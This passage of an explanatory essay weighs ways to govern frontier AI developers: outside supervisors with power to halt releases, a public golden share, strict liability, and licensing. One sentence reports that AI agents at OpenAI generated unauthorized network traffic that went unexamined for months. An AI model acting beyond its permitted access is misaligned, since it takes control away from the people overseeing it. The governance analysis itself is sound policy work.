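Rosenbacke and colleagues would turn the evaluator into a supervisor who can halt a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
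- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous AI agents operate outside a closed test environment

All participating developers would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay the supervisors. A named person who does not report to the chief executive would have the power to stop. Inside the company, each important decision would have a named owner and a record, written beforehand, of who objected and how the owner answered.

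They would also have developers publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If developers keep starting new models before anyone has finished checking the last ones, unanswered safety questions will pile up. In a recent example, OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026, but the company did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

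A supervisor could stop the risky release without winning a vote on the board. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that no developer has so far described anyone outside the company who can do this. OpenAI's safety committee comes close, but it belongs to a Foundation most of whose board members are also directors of the company.

Supervisors make mistakes too, and they may be too cautious about releases because the public would blame them for allowing a catastrophe but would seldom notice if they delayed a cure. A supervisor might block the release even if its risk were 1 in 10,000, when society would expect to gain about $3.9 billion from it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit how long a stop can last and give developers a fast appeal. Supervisors can also be too timid to intervene. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest powers,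 and the bank collapsed in 2023.

The authors also acknowledge that a developer could withdraw from the contract just when a stop would harm it most. A developer that accepted a stop alone would fall behind its rivals, so the authors suggest that the stops take effect only after a set number of companies have signed. Until then, they ask developers only to publish who can stop what, the decision records and the two timings, which any company could do by itself. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions and so may gain if developers adopt the idea.

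### A golden share for the public

A golden share is a single share that lets its holder veto certain decisions. Governments have often kept one after selling a state-owned company. In 2025 the US government received one in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. It lets the government veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing plants.

The legal tools already exist at AI developers. Anthropic's Class T share also carries special rights and no claim on profits. The main changes would be to give such a share a veto over dangerous releases and to have the public choose its holder. Public selection would answer the objection that the trustees of Anthropic's Trust choose their own successors and that the people they are supposed to protect cannot replace them.

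The design of the public body would matter a great deal, because if the president appointed its members, the government could use the share for its own ends. During Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, for example, a government with a golden share might have approved the company's next model only if Anthropic allowed the uses of Claude it had refused.

A legislature could instead appoint members for long, staggered terms, or choose citizens by lot and give them expert advice. Limiting the share to a veto over releases would also help, because its holder could delay a model but not order the company to build one. An American body would still answer only to Americans, even though a catastrophe could also kill people in other countries.

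Adding a golden share now would also require the consent of those who would lose power, including Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation. Legislators could mandate a golden share, but if they could pass such a law, they could also regulate releases directly.

### Making companies and investors pay

Strine would begin with strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm its AI caused even if the victims could not prove carelessness. Later, companies might earn a defense by showing with reliable evidence that their AI was safer than human decision-making alone, but they would never be excused for not understanding how the AI worked.

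Strict liability would change decisions about harms a company can afford to pay for. Suppose the $1 trillion developer has a different model, which would also add $5 billion to its value but has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $800 billion of damage to others. If the victims can't prove carelessness, shareholders expect to gain nearly $5 billion. If the company must pay regardless, they expect to lose about $3 billion, and even without a trust or public benefit charter, an ordinary board that cared only about profit would hold the model back.

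Requiring the company to pay $10 trillion would not prevent the original release, because the catastrophe would destroy the company anyway and shareholders would lose their $1 trillion either way. Strine therefore wants liability to pass up the chain of ownership until it reaches an entity that can pay in full, and to reach individual investors if none can. He is mainly worried about companies that use thinly funded subsidiaries in tax havens to avoid liability, but as worded, the rule would also apply to a large developer's shareholders.

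That would remove the imbalance, because the shareholders' expected gain of $4 billion would become an expected loss of $6 billion. It would also be very hard to put into practice. If investors split the bill in proportion to their holdings, someone with $10,000 of shares would owe $100,000. Many could not pay, and wealthy investors might sell to people or funds with little else to lose. Many of the remaining shareholders would be ordinary savers whose pension funds had bought the shares for them. These savers would have had no say in the release, and Strine criticizes institutions for neglecting their interests.

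Compulsory insurance would spread the cost and put a price on risk before any harm occurred, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion. Liability can also make developers too cautious, because they would pay for all the harm their models do but collect only part of the benefit. And if a catastrophe killed most of the people with a right to sue, the size of the damages would hardly matter.

### Regulating releases

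For the largest risks, then, the law has to apply before a model is released. A regulator could require a license for the most capable models and refuse one until the developer shows that its safeguards work. Unlike a trust, a regulator can bind every company in its territory. If a rival is 80% likely to cause the same harm anyway, one board's refusal to release saves the public an expected $2 billion, while a rule that stops both companies saves the full $10 billion.

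Rival countries could still develop dangerous AI. Strine points out that such AI will endanger people everywhere, no matter where its maker is incorporated, and urges the United States, the European Union and other wealthy democracies to cooperate. His proposed agreement would leave out China, at least at first.

Regulators may also know too little or act too late. Gadinis argues that Anthropic writes its own rules because it understands its technology better than any regulator, "who arrives on the scene many steps behind". An evaluator or supervisor inside the company could narrow that gap if it also reported to the government.

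Developers can also use their money to weaken the rules. Strine would require a supermajority of shareholders to approve a plan for any corporate political spending, and would ban company donations to partisan committees. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying with the fund's shares, but that promise does not cover the rest of the company's money.

### Are internal structures worth having in the meantime?

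A trust or a balancing duty can influence a release today, without waiting for a court or for a licensing law that might take years to pass. Internal structures can also cost little to run relative to the stakes. If trustees made even one bad release in fifty less likely, they would do as much for the public as giving it a 5% share of the proceeds.

Private rules can also become public ones. According to Gadinis, two rival laboratories adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within months of its publication in 2023. Bank supervision in the United States developed similarly. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that before the country had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through a shared clearing house and suspended or expelled those that failed. Legislators later took over this supervision.

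Developers may also have a commercial reason to keep the structures. Gadinis describes Anthropic's business as selling trust and predictability to banks, insurers and drugmakers, whereas a chatbot that depends on advertising earns more by holding people's attention. Customers who will leave after a safety failure give a developer a reason to be careful. But these customers mainly care whether Claude works safely for them, and a bank may be satisfied with a model that helps a terrorist elsewhere.

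The main argument against relying on internal structures is that they could delay regulation. Strine warns against the idea that society should trust the people developing a new technology, and a developer with an impressive board can make that idea more attractive. The danger is greatest if the company cites its own safeguards when asking legislators for a weaker law. It would be smaller if developers supported laws giving regulators the information and the power to halt a release that developers say their own guardians should have. Those laws would also apply to companies that have no guardians.
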